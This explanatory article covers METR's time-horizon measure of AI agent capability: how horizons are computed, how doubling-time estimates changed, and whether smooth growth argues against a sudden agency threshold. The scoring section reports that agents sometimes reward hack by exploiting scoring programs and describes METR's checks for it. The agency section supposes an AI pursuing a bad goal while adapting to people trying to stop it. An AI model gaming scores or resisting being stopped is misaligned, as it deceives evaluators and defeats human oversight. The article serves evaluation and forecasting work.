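# Whether smooth growth in AI agents' task horizons is evidence against an agency threshold

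## The measured trend and the claim it is used against

An AI agent's task horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need to do them. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), an organization that tests the capabilities of advanced AI systems, introduced the measure as the "time horizon" in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). Its researchers found that the horizon of the best agents had grown at a roughly constant exponential rate since 2019. This steady growth has since entered a debate over a different question, whether AI systems will gain the ability to pursue distant goals coherently by degrees or all at once. Some people take the smooth curve as evidence against a sudden change. Others think a sudden change could still come without any earlier sign of it in the curve.

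### AI agents and human time

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop with tools, so that it can take many steps towards a goal. On its own, a language model takes in text and produces more text. Developers wrap it in a program, usually called a scaffold, that gives it tools such as a command line or a code editor and feeds the result of each action back to it. The model then picks its next action, and the loop repeats until the model finishes or the run reaches its limit.

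To compare such agents over several years, METR measures a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person needs to do it. The agent's own steps or minutes would not give a consistent scale, because one system may write in one pass what another builds up in fifty small edits. For most tasks, METR pays software engineers, machine learning specialists and security experts to do the work and times them. A two-hour task takes such a person about two hours, however long the agent spends on it.

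A two-hour horizon in METR's results refers to tasks that take people about two hours, not to how long an agent can work alone, a distinction many readers miss. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where METR posts its measurements. The people METR times are new to each task, so their two hours are closer to those of a new hire or freelancer than to those of somebody who already knows the code.

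The time a task takes people predicted AI models' success on it rather well. According to METR's summary of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, the models of early 2025 completed almost all tasks that took people less than four minutes, but fewer than one in ten of those that took more than about four hours. The same models outperformed experts on most exam-style questions. METR's explanation was that agents struggled more with stringing together long sequences of actions than with the skill or knowledge needed for any single step.

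The measure depends on what counts as one task. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task, since a thousand people could each take one without knowing what the others had found. Its example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers what has already failed. Length in this sense reflects how much of the work depends on earlier work, which is one reason people connect the horizon with agency.

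A time horizon has to be defined at a chosen success rate, because agents fail some short tasks and complete some longer ones. METR's main figure uses 50%, so an agent's horizon is the time humans need for tasks that the agent has a 50% chance of completing, according to a curve fitted to its results.

### Exponential growth and the reported trend

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. The doubling time is the stretch in which it multiplies by two; for task horizons, it is the calendar time in which the best available horizon doubles. Suppose that the best agent today has a horizon of one hour and that the doubling time is seven months. The best agent will have a horizon of two hours in seven months and four hours in fourteen, and after thirty-five months, a little under three years, the figure will be thirty-two hours. With H₀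 for the horizon at the start, d for the doubling time and t for the time that has passed, the rule is

H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/d)

On an ordinary graph, growth of this kind is hard to read. The step from one minute to two disappears at the bottom of the page next to the step from sixteen hours to thirty-two, although each is a single doubling. A logarithmic scale gives equal heights to equal factors, so that both steps take up the same space. Exponential growth then becomes a straight line, and the algebra is short. Taking logarithms to base 2 of the rule above gives

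log₂ H(t) = log₂ H₀ + t/d

which is the equation of a straight line with slope 1/d. The shorter the doubling time, the steeper the line. A lasting change in the doubling time would put a bend in it, and a single sudden gain would put a step in it.

In March 2025 METR reported that AI agents' task horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In November 2026 it reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months. Both figures are for the best agents of their time, at a 50% success rate, on tasks mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

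At the older rate, a doubling every seven months, the horizon grows by a factor of about 3.3 in a year. At the newer rate, a doubling every 3.6 months, it grows by a factor of about ten. An agent with a one-hour horizon would reach a forty-hour working week in a little over three years at the older rate and in about nineteen months at the newer one. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in the full title of METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the capabilities that matter for AI research and development are also "getting harder to measure".

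METR (2026) described the 2019 to 2025 trend in its original data as "smooth". Forecasters value the trend as much for its steepness as for its smoothness, because measurement errors shift forecast dates less when growth is steep. If METR's horizons were all too high by a factor of ten, they would be off by about 3.3 doublings. At seven months per doubling, that is about twenty-three months, so METR could say that an error of that size moves a forecast date by only about two years. At 3.6 months per doubling, the same error moves the date by about one year. Both estimates assume that the doubling time stays constant.

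### Agency and the claim of a threshold

Agency here means the ability to choose steps towards a distant goal, keep to that goal over many steps, and change the plan when a step fails. Suppose a company asks an AI agent to find out why its payroll program pays a few employees twice each month, without listing the steps. The agent has to reproduce the error, guess at a cause and test the guess. The guess is wrong, because the duplicate payments come from a second program that nobody mentioned. An agent with little agency may patch the first program anyway, or drift into tidying up code unrelated to payroll. One with more agency will go back to what the company wanted, drop its first idea and look for other sources of the payments.

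The words "agent" and "agency" are easy to confuse. Any language model in a loop with tools counts as an AI agent, even if it drifts off task after three steps. Such a system may have a little agency or a lot.

An agency threshold, if there is one, is a point in AI development at which coherent pursuit of long-range goals appears, or becomes different in kind from what came before. On this view, systems below the threshold may still handle more and longer tasks every year because they know more, make fewer mistakes and have met more problems of the usual types. The payroll agent might succeed for those reasons alone, having seen many payroll bugs in its training. It would still lack the ability to keep pursuing a goal in a setting unlike any it had met and to work out for itself, over weeks, what the goal requires. A system past the threshold would have that ability in general and would apply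 it to software, business or politics. People who find the idea plausible disagree about what would cause the change.

A claim of this form is consistent with any amount of steady progress before the threshold, and it does not specify when the threshold will be reached. The claim matters for safety because a system that pursues a bad goal for months, adapting as people try to stop it, can usually do more harm than one that pursues it for ten minutes. If agency develops gradually, people will encounter weak forms of this problem before strong ones.

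### The dispute and what turns on it

People who treat the curve as evidence against a threshold reason roughly as follows. Agency should matter most on long tasks, so if it had already arrived suddenly, the time horizon should have jumped well above the trend line, and it has not done so since 2019. If the threshold is still ahead, systems that are partly over it will probably come first, and the curve will start to steepen before anything drastic happens.

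The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt makes a similar observation in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), though he was writing about the speed of progress and not about agency. He had seen reasonably good arguments for very fast progress in 2025. Developers were greatly scaling up reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and completing much larger training runs, which together might have produced an eight-hour task horizon by August. Both kinds of scaling went ahead, but progress was only somewhat faster than the historical rate, without "any very large jumps". If agency emerges suddenly from more training, this was at least an opportunity for a large jump to appear, and none did.

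The reply is that a smooth trend can still break. Every point on the curve comes from a system that already exists, and if none of those systems has crossed the threshold, the curve would look the same whether the threshold lay a year ahead or did not exist. Someone can give this reply and still think a jump unlikely, as long as the curve is not their reason. The closest argument in commentary on METR's graph concerns breakthroughs. In *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, the Substack writer foxphilip describes an earlier advance that made models much better at tasks requiring logical thinking. Foxphilip says such advances are hard to anticipate, and that another one, perhaps in continual learning (a model's ability to go on learning after its release), could speed progress up further. This argument is about pace, and an agency threshold is a stronger idea, but both rest on the point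 that past data on a graph do not reflect the next discovery.

The faster doubling that METR reported in November 2026 could be the beginning of the promised warning, or it could be ordinary progress that has sped up because developers now spend more and have better tools.

The answer determines whether anyone can use the trend to plan ahead. METR has used it that way from the start. It calculated that if the seven-month doubling trend continued for two to four more years, agents would be capable of a wide range of week-long tasks, and that if it continued to the end of the decade, they would be capable of month-long projects. Dates like these help a company decide which work to reorganize first, and let a safety team design tests for agents that can do month-long projects before any exist. Others have gone further. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) reports that optimists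 cite the chart as proof that machines with general human ability are close, that people worried about safety cite it as a sign of catastrophe, and that chief executives have changed strategy because AI might one day replace whole departments. As the newspaper points out, the chart measures none of those things, and its tasks come only from programming and AI research.

Plans based on the trend can go wrong even if there is no threshold. In January 2026, the best measured agent had a horizon of about five hours, and the long-run trend pointed to somewhat less than twenty by December. Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster of AI progress who now works at METR, forecast a median of twenty-four because growth seemed to have sped up. Within weeks, METR estimated a newer model's horizon at about twelve hours, with a margin of error from 5.3 to 66. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026)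 recounts that by March she expected a horizon of more than a hundred hours by the end of the year on software tasks like METR's, if anyone could still build tasks long enough to check.

Cotra's mistake was about speed, and a few months of new measurements were enough to expose it. New measurements might not reveal a mistake about a threshold. Accurate tests of agents below the threshold could still be a poor guide to how agents above it behave, and the trend line would not show when agents crossed it. If the curve steepens before a threshold, laboratories and governments can tie their precautions to the horizon and tighten them as the curve steepens. If it doesn't, they have to take those precautions while the curve still looks ordinary, and accept the burden without knowing whether a threshold exists.

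## How a task horizon is measured

Each point on METR's curve comes from one agent's attempts at a task suite, a fixed collection of tasks that skilled people have also attempted. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), the full version of METR's March 2025 announcement, explains how METR calculates a horizon from those attempts. METR has replaced the suite twice since that announcement.

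### Choosing tasks and timing people

The first suite had 170 tasks. Of these, 97 came from HCAST, a collection of software tasks that take people between one minute and thirty hours. Seven came from RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research problems that take about eight hours each. Kwa and colleagues added 66 tasks of one to thirty seconds, so that the suite could also measure models released before 2023.

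The shortest tasks are little more than quiz questions. In one that takes people three seconds, the agent must pick which of four file names belongs to a shell script. A nine-minute task is to find and fix a fault in the input files of a molecular simulation. In a task that takes just under an hour, the agent works out from examples how to convert data from one format to another, then writes a program to do it. One eight-hour task is to speed up a tool for testing trading strategies about thirtyfold by writing code for a graphics processor, while keeping all the tool's functions.

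Each task comes with full instructions and a program that quickly scores the answer. METR chose self-contained tasks so that neither a person nor an agent would need to know a project's history or ask a colleague. Automatic scoring makes the test easy to repeat, but it leaves out work whose success is slow to confirm or open to argument.

To time the tasks, METR hired people with an average of about five years' experience in their fields. It generally gave them the same instructions and tools as the agents and asked them to finish as quickly as they could. They made more than 800 attempts at tasks in the first suite, which took 2,529 hours. On the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, only 286 of 558 attempts succeeded.

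A task's human time is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, METR multiplies the two times and takes the square root, which gives two hours. The ordinary average would be two and a half. If too few people or none succeeded, METR uses an expert's estimate instead, as it did for 21 tasks in the first suite. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) put the share of tasks with estimated times at 29% for the second suite, where about four people typically attempted each task.

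Leaving out failed attempts can make a task's estimated length too short. If somebody gives up after ten hours, the task can take more than ten hours, but the average doesn't include that attempt. In the LessWrong post *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) took failed attempts into account and got horizons 28 to 47% longer. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the calculation.

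The choice of people matters more. In an experiment with METR's own code, Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took five to eighteen times as long to fix a problem as the code's maintainers did. The agents did about as well as the contractors' times predicted, and worse than the maintainers' times predicted. If the same ratio held elsewhere, a task that METR counts as two hours long would take someone who knew the code well between seven and twenty-four minutes.

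### Running and scoring the agent

METR first tries a new model on a small practice set, where it chooses a scaffold that suits the model and fixes faults unrelated to the model's ability. It then runs the agent on the test set. Kwa and colleagues ran each agent about eight times on each task, while METR's current description gives six runs per task, or roughly a thousand in total. The runs are independent, and each ends when the agent finishes or reaches a limit on time or on the amount of text it may process.

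METR then looks for reward hacking, where an agent gets a passing score by exploiting a weakness in the scoring program instead of doing the task. Language models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, and several people review those runs and change the scores where necessary. The evaluation usually takes at least one or two weeks.

METR counts every run as a pass or a fail. Many tasks have only these two results. Others give a score on a scale, and for those METR sets a pass mark at roughly human level. On HCAST tasks, the mark is the target score that the human participants were trying to reach, and on RE-Bench tasks, the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours. An agent that narrowly misses the mark on every run therefore has a success rate of zero on that task.

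### From success rates to a horizon

METR now has a success rate for each task and, next to it, the task's human time. It summarizes these pairs with a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from near 100% for very short tasks to near zero for very long ones. The formula is

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here p is the chance that the agent completes a task, and t is the time the task takes a human. The logistic function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. A fitting program finds the values of h and β that make the observed passes and failures most likely.

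The agent's 50% horizon is h, because when a task's human time equals h, the two logarithms cancel and the success probability is σ(0), or one half. The parameter β sets the steepness of the curve. An agent with a large β passes nearly all tasks shorter than h and almost none longer, while an agent with a small β succeeds gradually less often as tasks get longer.

METR gives similar tasks less weight in the fit. The tasks come in families, and each task in a family of n counts 1/√n as much as a task that stands alone, so sixteen variants of the same problem count as much as four unrelated tasks.

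The same curve gives horizons at other success rates. A success rate of 80% means odds of four to one, and under the formula the odds of success are (h/t)^β. The 80% horizon is the value of t for which (h/t)^β equals 4, which is

t = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

For example, OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a task horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%, according to METR's results as given in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a series of LessWrong posts. The first horizon, 137 minutes, is about 5.5 times the second, so 5.5^β = 4 and β is log 4 divided by log 5.5, or about 0.8.

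Once h and β are known, the formula gives the rest of the curve. GPT-5 should succeed on about 89% of attempts at ten-minute tasks, 66% at one-hour tasks and 26% at eight-hour tasks. Each doubling of a task's length cuts the odds of success by a little over 40%. Because the slope is gentle, an agent with a horizon of about two hours completes some tasks that take people a whole day.

Other models have curves of a similar shape. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to a β between about 0.8 and 1. Models are therefore dependable only on tasks much shorter than their 50% horizons. Extrapolating the formula to a 99% success rate gives GPT-5 a horizon of about half a minute. METR doesn't publish horizons at that level, because measuring them would require many more very short tasks and a few broken tasks could distort the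 result.

### What a 50% success rate means

An agent's success rate can vary widely among tasks of similar length, so a 50% horizon does not mean that it has an even chance on each task of that length. In METR's results for tasks that take people between ninety minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

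Chance alone is very unlikely to produce this pattern. If GPT-5 had a 50% chance of success on every task, all six runs would succeed on only about one task in 64 and all fail on about as many, so nearly all tasks would have mixed results. The 50% therefore mostly reflects which tasks the agent can do, and less how often it fails on tasks it can do. Kwa and colleagues also found that different models tend to succeed on the same tasks, with an average correlation of about 0.73. Two tasks that take people the same time can differ greatly in difficulty for a model.

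The pattern is also relevant to agency. If an agent lost track of its goal at random, with a risk that depended only on the task's length, it would pass the same task on some runs and fail it on others. Consistent failure looks more like a missing skill, although an agent that always gave up at the same kind of obstacle would also fail consistently.

A task horizon is different from an agent's running time. A thousand mathematics problems don't make one long task, and neither does a search for a few facts in ten million words, because many people or many copies of a model could divide the work. An eight-hour horizon also doesn't mean that an agent can do a professional's day of work. Most jobs involve dealing with other people, and no program can score success in those jobs. METR has found similar exponential growth in other fields, but the horizons there differ from those on software tasks.

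### The record across three suites

The tasks in the first suite soon became too short for the best agents. METR (2026) explained in its February progress report that most of the tasks behind the original horizons had taken people eight hours or less. In January 2026, METR introduced a second suite of 228 tasks. It added 73, removed 15 and revised 53, in most cases to fix confusing descriptions, faulty scoring or openings for reward hacking. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but only five of those 31 had measured human completion times, and METR relied on estimates for the rest.

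By May 2026 the second suite also had too few long tasks for the strongest agents. When METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its results that month, it posted a notice that measurements above sixteen hours were unreliable. To find the task length at which an agent's success rate falls to 50%, METR needs many tasks that the agent often fails. The second suite had no task longer than thirty hours and few close to that length, so METR had almost no data for the long end of the strongest agents' curves. The position of that end depended on the mathematical form of the curve and on results from much shorter tasks.

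In a March 2026 research note, METR showed that a model's measured horizon can fall when its results improve. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about twelve hours, but when METR's researcher changed all its failures on tasks under fifteen minutes to successes, the horizon fell to nine hours. The formula predicts near-certain success on very easy tasks, so a few failures there flatten the fitted curve, which then reaches 50% at a longer task length. Small groups of tasks also affected the estimate. Removing the tasks METR had made public from the original results lowered the horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because this excluded the model's strong results on the five RE-Bench tasks.

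Kinniment and colleagues introduced the third suite in November 2026. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the suite includes more open-ended tasks and tasks that METR expects to take people far longer than those in the original suite. METR also tried models on a few judgment tasks, where success is hard or slow to check, and the models did worse on these than on coding. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) cites a report in The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish verifiable tasks that take a person about a working week.

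The table gives 50% horizons for selected models. The GPT-2 figure comes from Kwa and colleagues, the GPT-6 Astra figure from Faisal, and the rest from METR. METR re-measured only some models on the second suite, partly because companies had withdrawn some of the others and the oldest models needed a different scaffold.

| Model | Released | First suite (March 2025) | Second suite (January 2026) | Third suite (November 2026) |
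|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds | – | – |
| GPT-4 (first version) | 2023 | 5 min | 3.5 min | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2025 | 56 min | 1 h | – |
| o3 | 2025 | 1 h 34 min | 2 h 1 min | – |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 2 h 17 min | 3 h 34 min | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2025 | 4 h 49 min | 5 h 20 min | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | – | 11 h 59 min | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | – | – | about one working week |

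The figures for the second suite are from January 2026, except the one for Claude Opus 4.6. In March METR corrected a mistake in its fitting program that had made all the curves slightly too flat. The correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, so the January figures for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 are probably somewhat high.

If a working week is forty hours, the step from GPT-2 to GPT-6 Astra is a little over sixteen doublings. Some of the differences between columns come from changes in the tests. When METR moved from the first suite to the second, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and the first GPT-4's fell by 35%, although neither model had changed. Lower figures for old models and higher ones for new models make the growth look faster. The software that runs the tests also has some effect. On the first suite's tasks, o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes under METR's own system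 and 78 minutes under its replacement. The third suite changed the kind of task as well as the length, so a step between the last two rows of the table could come partly from the tasks.

A sudden jump in ability could still appear in this record. METR fits each model's curve separately, and, as Nguyen and Fithian point out, the fit does not use release dates. The calculation therefore does not pull a new model's horizon towards the trend of earlier ones. The exponential pattern appears only when METR plots the finished horizons against release dates.

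The results would show the full size of a jump, however, only if the suite contained enough tasks of the right length. From May to November 2026, METR had no reliable way to measure horizons above sixteen hours. An agent that reached a hundred hours in that period might have been hard to distinguish from one at twenty on the second suite. METR also had no published horizons for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Grok 4.3 when it posted its notice, and it warns readers not to treat its list as a complete record of the most capable models.

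## What smooth means, and how smooth the growth has been

Growth in task horizons could be smooth in three senses. It may have no level jumps, meaning no model's horizon is far above what the trend predicted for its release date. Its slope may not change, meaning the doubling time stays the same from year to year. Or a single simple curve, such as an exponential, may pass close to all the points.

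A straight line on a logarithmic scale has all three properties, which is probably why people rarely separate them. Real data can have some without the others. If the doubling time shrank a little every month, no model would stand out from its neighbors and a gently bending curve would fit well, but the slope would still have changed. If one model jumped ahead and the next few made no progress, growth could return to its old line, and the long-run doubling time would be the same despite the large jump. An agency threshold might appear as a jump or as a change of slope, so a good overall fit is evidence against a threshold only if it is close enough to rule out both.

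### Steps from one model to the next

One can look for a level jump by comparing the rise in task horizon between two models with the rise the trend predicts for the time between their releases. Both can be measured in doublings. A rise from a to b is log₂(b/a) doublings, and the trend predicts t/d doublings over t months, where d is the doubling time in months.

The steps in mid-2025 were small. In the METR results that tdo lists, OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of 1 hour 32 minutes in April, xAI's Grok 4 reached 1 hour 50 minutes in July, and GPT-5 reached 2 hours 17 minutes in August. The total rise was 0.57 doublings, compared with the 0.53 expected from a seven-month doubling time.

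Growth was less smooth in the older record. On METR's first suite, GPT-3 had a horizon of nine seconds, GPT-3.5 one of 36 seconds and the first GPT-4 one of five minutes. The horizon doubled twice in the almost 22 months from GPT-3 to GPT-3.5, when the seven-month trend predicts about three doublings. It doubled three more times in the following year, up to GPT-4, when the trend predicts 1.7. Measured from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 was a jump in level to about two and a half times the expected horizon. Measured from GPT-3, it was close to the trend, because the jump made up for the earlier slow growth. These figures depend partly on quiz-like tasks that take people a few seconds and are a poor guide to difficulty, so the exact sizes deserve little weight.

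*WeirdML Time Horizons* applies METR's idea to a separate benchmark of unusual machine learning problems and shows a clearer jump. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, had a horizon of 1.9 hours. OpenAI's o1-preview, the company's first model trained to reason at length before answering, had 6.2 hours in September. That is a rise of 1.7 doublings in under three months, compared with the 0.6 expected from the benchmark's overall doubling time of 4.8 months. The 95% intervals of the two models do not overlap. The horizon then rose by less than half a doubling over the next seven months. By April 2025 the total rise since Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 2.1 doublings, almost exactly what would be expected from steady growth.

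Growth can look smooth over several years even if it includes jumps of about a doubling above the trend, as long as slower growth before or after offsets them. But a jump that changed what AI agents can do in general should last, so later models would stay above the old trend line.

### How large a jump could pass unseen

Claude Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Claude Opus 4.5. On METR's second suite, its horizon was about twelve hours, against 5 hours 20 minutes for the older model. That is an increase of 1.2 doublings, and even a doubling time of 3.6 months predicts only 0.7, so Opus 4.6 looks like a modest level jump. But the 95% interval that Cotra gives for its horizon runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. From this interval alone, the new model's horizon could be the same as the older model's or twelve times as long.

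The width of the interval in doublings is

log₂(66 / 5.3) ≈ 3.6

That is about 13 months of growth at 3.6 months per doubling, or more than two years at the older rate of seven months.

The interval is also lopsided, with its top 2.5 doublings above the estimate and its bottom 1.2 below. An agent with a true horizon of 66 hours could have produced the same 12-hour estimate, so a single release could have added nine extra months of growth at the recent pace without METR being able to confirm it. An estimate with an interval of this shape must be more than 1.2 doublings above the trend, a factor of about 2.3, before the interval rules out a model that is on the trend. At the top of the second suite's range, METR would therefore usually miss a doubling beyond the trend and could miss a fivefold jump.

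Comparisons between two models are somewhat more precise than their separate intervals imply. METR finds each interval by randomly resampling task families, tasks and attempts, then refitting the curve for that model alone. Since all models attempt mostly the same tasks, a suite that happened to favor AI agents would raise both horizons, and part of the error would cancel in the comparison. A jump that later models kept would also appear in several data points. Neither effect helps much with the newest model, whose curve extends past the longest tasks in the suite, unlike those of older models.

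More attempts at the same tasks would not narrow the interval much either. If an agent's runs at a task were independent, with the success rates predicted by the kind of curve METR uses, about 60% of sets of runs would be all passes or all failures. Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% were, so a seventh run on a task that an agent has already failed six times adds very little information.

Adding long tasks to a suite temporarily narrows the uncertainty in horizon estimates. On the first suite, Claude Opus 4.5 had an estimate of 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. A commenter on the LessWrong post *How to game the METR plot* considered that range too wide for reliable conclusions. METR reported that the second suite cut the upper end of the interval from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. Within weeks, Opus 4.6 had reached the limit of the new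 suite, and its upper end was 5.5 times its estimate.

The choice of statistical method adds further uncertainty. In METR's March 2026 note, a researcher refitted the results of Opus 4.6 in eleven other ways. One gave every model the same slope, and another allowed a small chance of failure on even the easiest tasks. Others, such as a rolling average of success rates over tasks of similar length, assumed no formula. The 50% horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5, and most of the alternatives lowered it, by up to 35%. The researcher also tested how well each method predicted the results for each family of tasks when that family was left out of the fit. The shared slope did best, but several other methods were nearly as good.

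Errors in the human times bias the results in the same direction. METR estimates that about 80% of individual attempts fell within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert guesses within a factor of four. When times are noisy, the longest ones are likely to be overestimates, which inflates the horizons of the strongest agents. METR's researcher added more noise to the times, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to times without noise. The estimate for Opus 4.6 fell from twelve hours to 7 hours 38 minutes, while models before Opus 4.5 hardly changed. If Opus 4.5's horizon stayed at its January value, the step from it to Opus 4.6 would shrink from 1.2 doublings to 0.5, though the same correction might lower Opus 4.5's horizon too. The researcher stressed that the uncertainty of this method is very large.

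### The doubling time has not stayed constant

The record on slope is clearer, and it goes against steady growth. METR's first estimate, a doubling about every seven months, covered models from 2019 to early 2025. According to an early version of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, growth from 2023 to 2025 matched the longer trend to within 11% when very short tasks were excluded, which suggested a constant slope. But Kwa and colleagues wrote in their abstract that growth might have sped up in 2024. A later post, *METR Time Horizons*, reports that METR's faster estimate for that period was a doubling every three to five months, based on only six data points.

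Later estimates confirmed the faster pace. Greenblatt put the doubling time at about 210 days over the long run, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. The LessWrong post *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* reanalyzed the second suite and found a doubling time of 4.3 months, with a 95% interval of 3.7 to 5.1 months, which excludes seven months.

| Source | Models covered | Doubling time |
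|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues | 2019 to early 2025 | about 7 months |
| Greenblatt | 2024 | 185 days (6.1 months) |
| Greenblatt | 2025, to August | 135 days (4.4 months) |
| *WeirdML Time Horizons* | June 2023 to February 2026, separate benchmark | 4.8 months (3.8–5.8) |
| *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* | second suite, to GPT-5.2 | 4.3 months (3.7–5.1) |
| *METR Time Horizons* | recent models, early 2026 | about 3.5 months |
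| Kinniment and colleagues | best agents, November 2026 | about 3.6 months |

Part of the speed-up comes from the change of suite, which lowered the first GPT-4's horizon and raised GPT-5's. The two models came out just under 29 months apart. Between them, the horizon doubled 4.8 times on the first suite, or once every six months, and 5.9 times on the second, or once every 4.9 months. So the new tasks shortened the doubling time by more than a month. METR cautioned that it could not compare growth on the two suites over the whole period, because it had not tested any model from before 2023 on the new one.

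The new tasks cannot account for all of the speedup. Greenblatt's figures for 2025 came from the first suite, WeirdML uses its own tasks, and *METR Time Horizons* notes that a second index of AI progress also sped up in 2024. So the doubling time has roughly halved since METR's first estimate.

Mistakes in the human times would not remove the change either. In November 2026, ErnestScribbler carried the uncertainty in every task's human time through to the final trend. The intervals around the horizons widened by 14%, and a systematic error the size of the typical difference between two people would move all horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time still moved by less than 10% in every version. Multiplying every horizon by the same factor shifts the whole line on a logarithmic scale without changing its slope.

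An error that grows with task length would change the slope of the trend line, and ErnestScribbler could not test for one such error because METR has not released the necessary data. If METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, the recorded times for long tasks are too short. For example, if the people timed on 16-hour tasks were twice as fast as those timed on ten-minute tasks, the two lengths would be 7.6 doublings apart instead of the 6.6 METR counts, and growth over that range would be about 15% faster than the graph shows.

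It is harder to tell whether the faster growth began with a change of slope or a single jump. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR used unreleased models and internal data to estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. The estimate uses an index that combines many benchmarks, so it measures progress separately from the task horizon. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), points out that someone who looked only at public models could read the same period as a single jump at Claude Mythos, with the rate of progress otherwise unchanged. With the internal models included, the rise looks like a lasting acceleration. People outside the companies see only some of the data points, and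 with few points a jump and a change of slope can look alike.

### Rival curves through the same points

METR justified the exponential by comparing it with other curves. For models released from early 2019 to March 2025, the exponential fitted much better than a straight line on an ordinary scale or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. METR dismissed an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, because it had seen no sign of growth slowing. The left half of a sigmoid looks like an exponential, so a fit to that half alone can put the ceiling almost anywhere.

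The exponential fit the early data well. METR reported an R² of 0.98, meaning that the line accounted for 98% of the variation in the logarithms of the horizons. But a high R² is easier to reach when the data span a wide range, and these horizons doubled 10.7 times between GPT-2's two seconds and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 56 minutes. If the models were spread evenly over that range, an R² of 0.98 would leave a typical error of about 0.4 doublings, or a factor of 1.35, and a single model could be off by a whole doubling without lowering the R² much.

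The 80% horizons show a similar trend, but METR (2026) warned in a January note that they are not fully independent of the 50% horizons, so they are not a fully separate confirmation. Both come from the same two-parameter curve, so better results on long, hard tasks can even lower a model's 80% horizon.

The LessWrong reanalysis tested how well the data on the second suite could distinguish between growth curves. It used a Bayesian model from educational testing, in which each AI model has an ability, each task has a difficulty, and the chance of success depends on the gap between them. A task's difficulty rises with the logarithm of the time it takes a human, plus a random term for tasks that are harder or easier than their length suggests. The reanalysis compared four versions of this model, each with a different curve for ability over calendar time. A straight line in ability gives exponential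 growth in the horizon, a quadratic gives faster-than-exponential growth, a power law can give either, and a saturating curve levels off.

All four paths fitted the past about equally well, but their forecasts differed widely. Their scores for predicting left-out results differed by at most about six points, and the data gave no good reason to prefer one. The average date for a horizon of one month was September 2028 on the exponential path and November 2027 on the quadratic one. The horizon almost never reached one month on the saturating path. The true uncertainty was larger still, according to the post, because the model treated the human times as exact.

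A METR researcher replied that the second suite starts in 2023 and that most of the rival shapes would probably fit badly if the data went back to 2019. The author then refitted all four shapes to the combined data from both suites. The scores were even closer, at most about three points apart, but the models from before Claude 3.5 Sonnet created a visible kink that no single smooth curve fit well. The author thought a line with a bend at about the time of o1 looked better, but did not fit one. Growth over the full period is therefore not quite smooth in the sense of following one simple curve. Over the recent part, too many smooth curves fit the data to tell which one the growth follows.

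In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argue for a plateau. They fitted a sigmoid to the horizons of the 15 models that METR had labeled state of the art, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Its steepest point, after which growth slows, fell on June 6, 2025. Kwa and colleagues had also fitted a sigmoid, but its steepest point was far in the future. Ge, Bastani and Bastani's sigmoid had a mean squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's exponential.

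Most of that advantage comes from how Ge and colleagues measured errors. They took the difference in minutes between the fitted and measured horizons, so a ten-minute error counted the same for GPT-4, with its five-minute horizon, as for GPT-5. A few recent models with long horizons dominated the total error. METR fitted its line by minimizing errors on a logarithmic scale, where being off by a factor of two counts the same at any horizon. Ge and colleagues describe the two curves as not directly comparable, and they aimed to show how fragile the exponential forecasts were rather than to offer their own.

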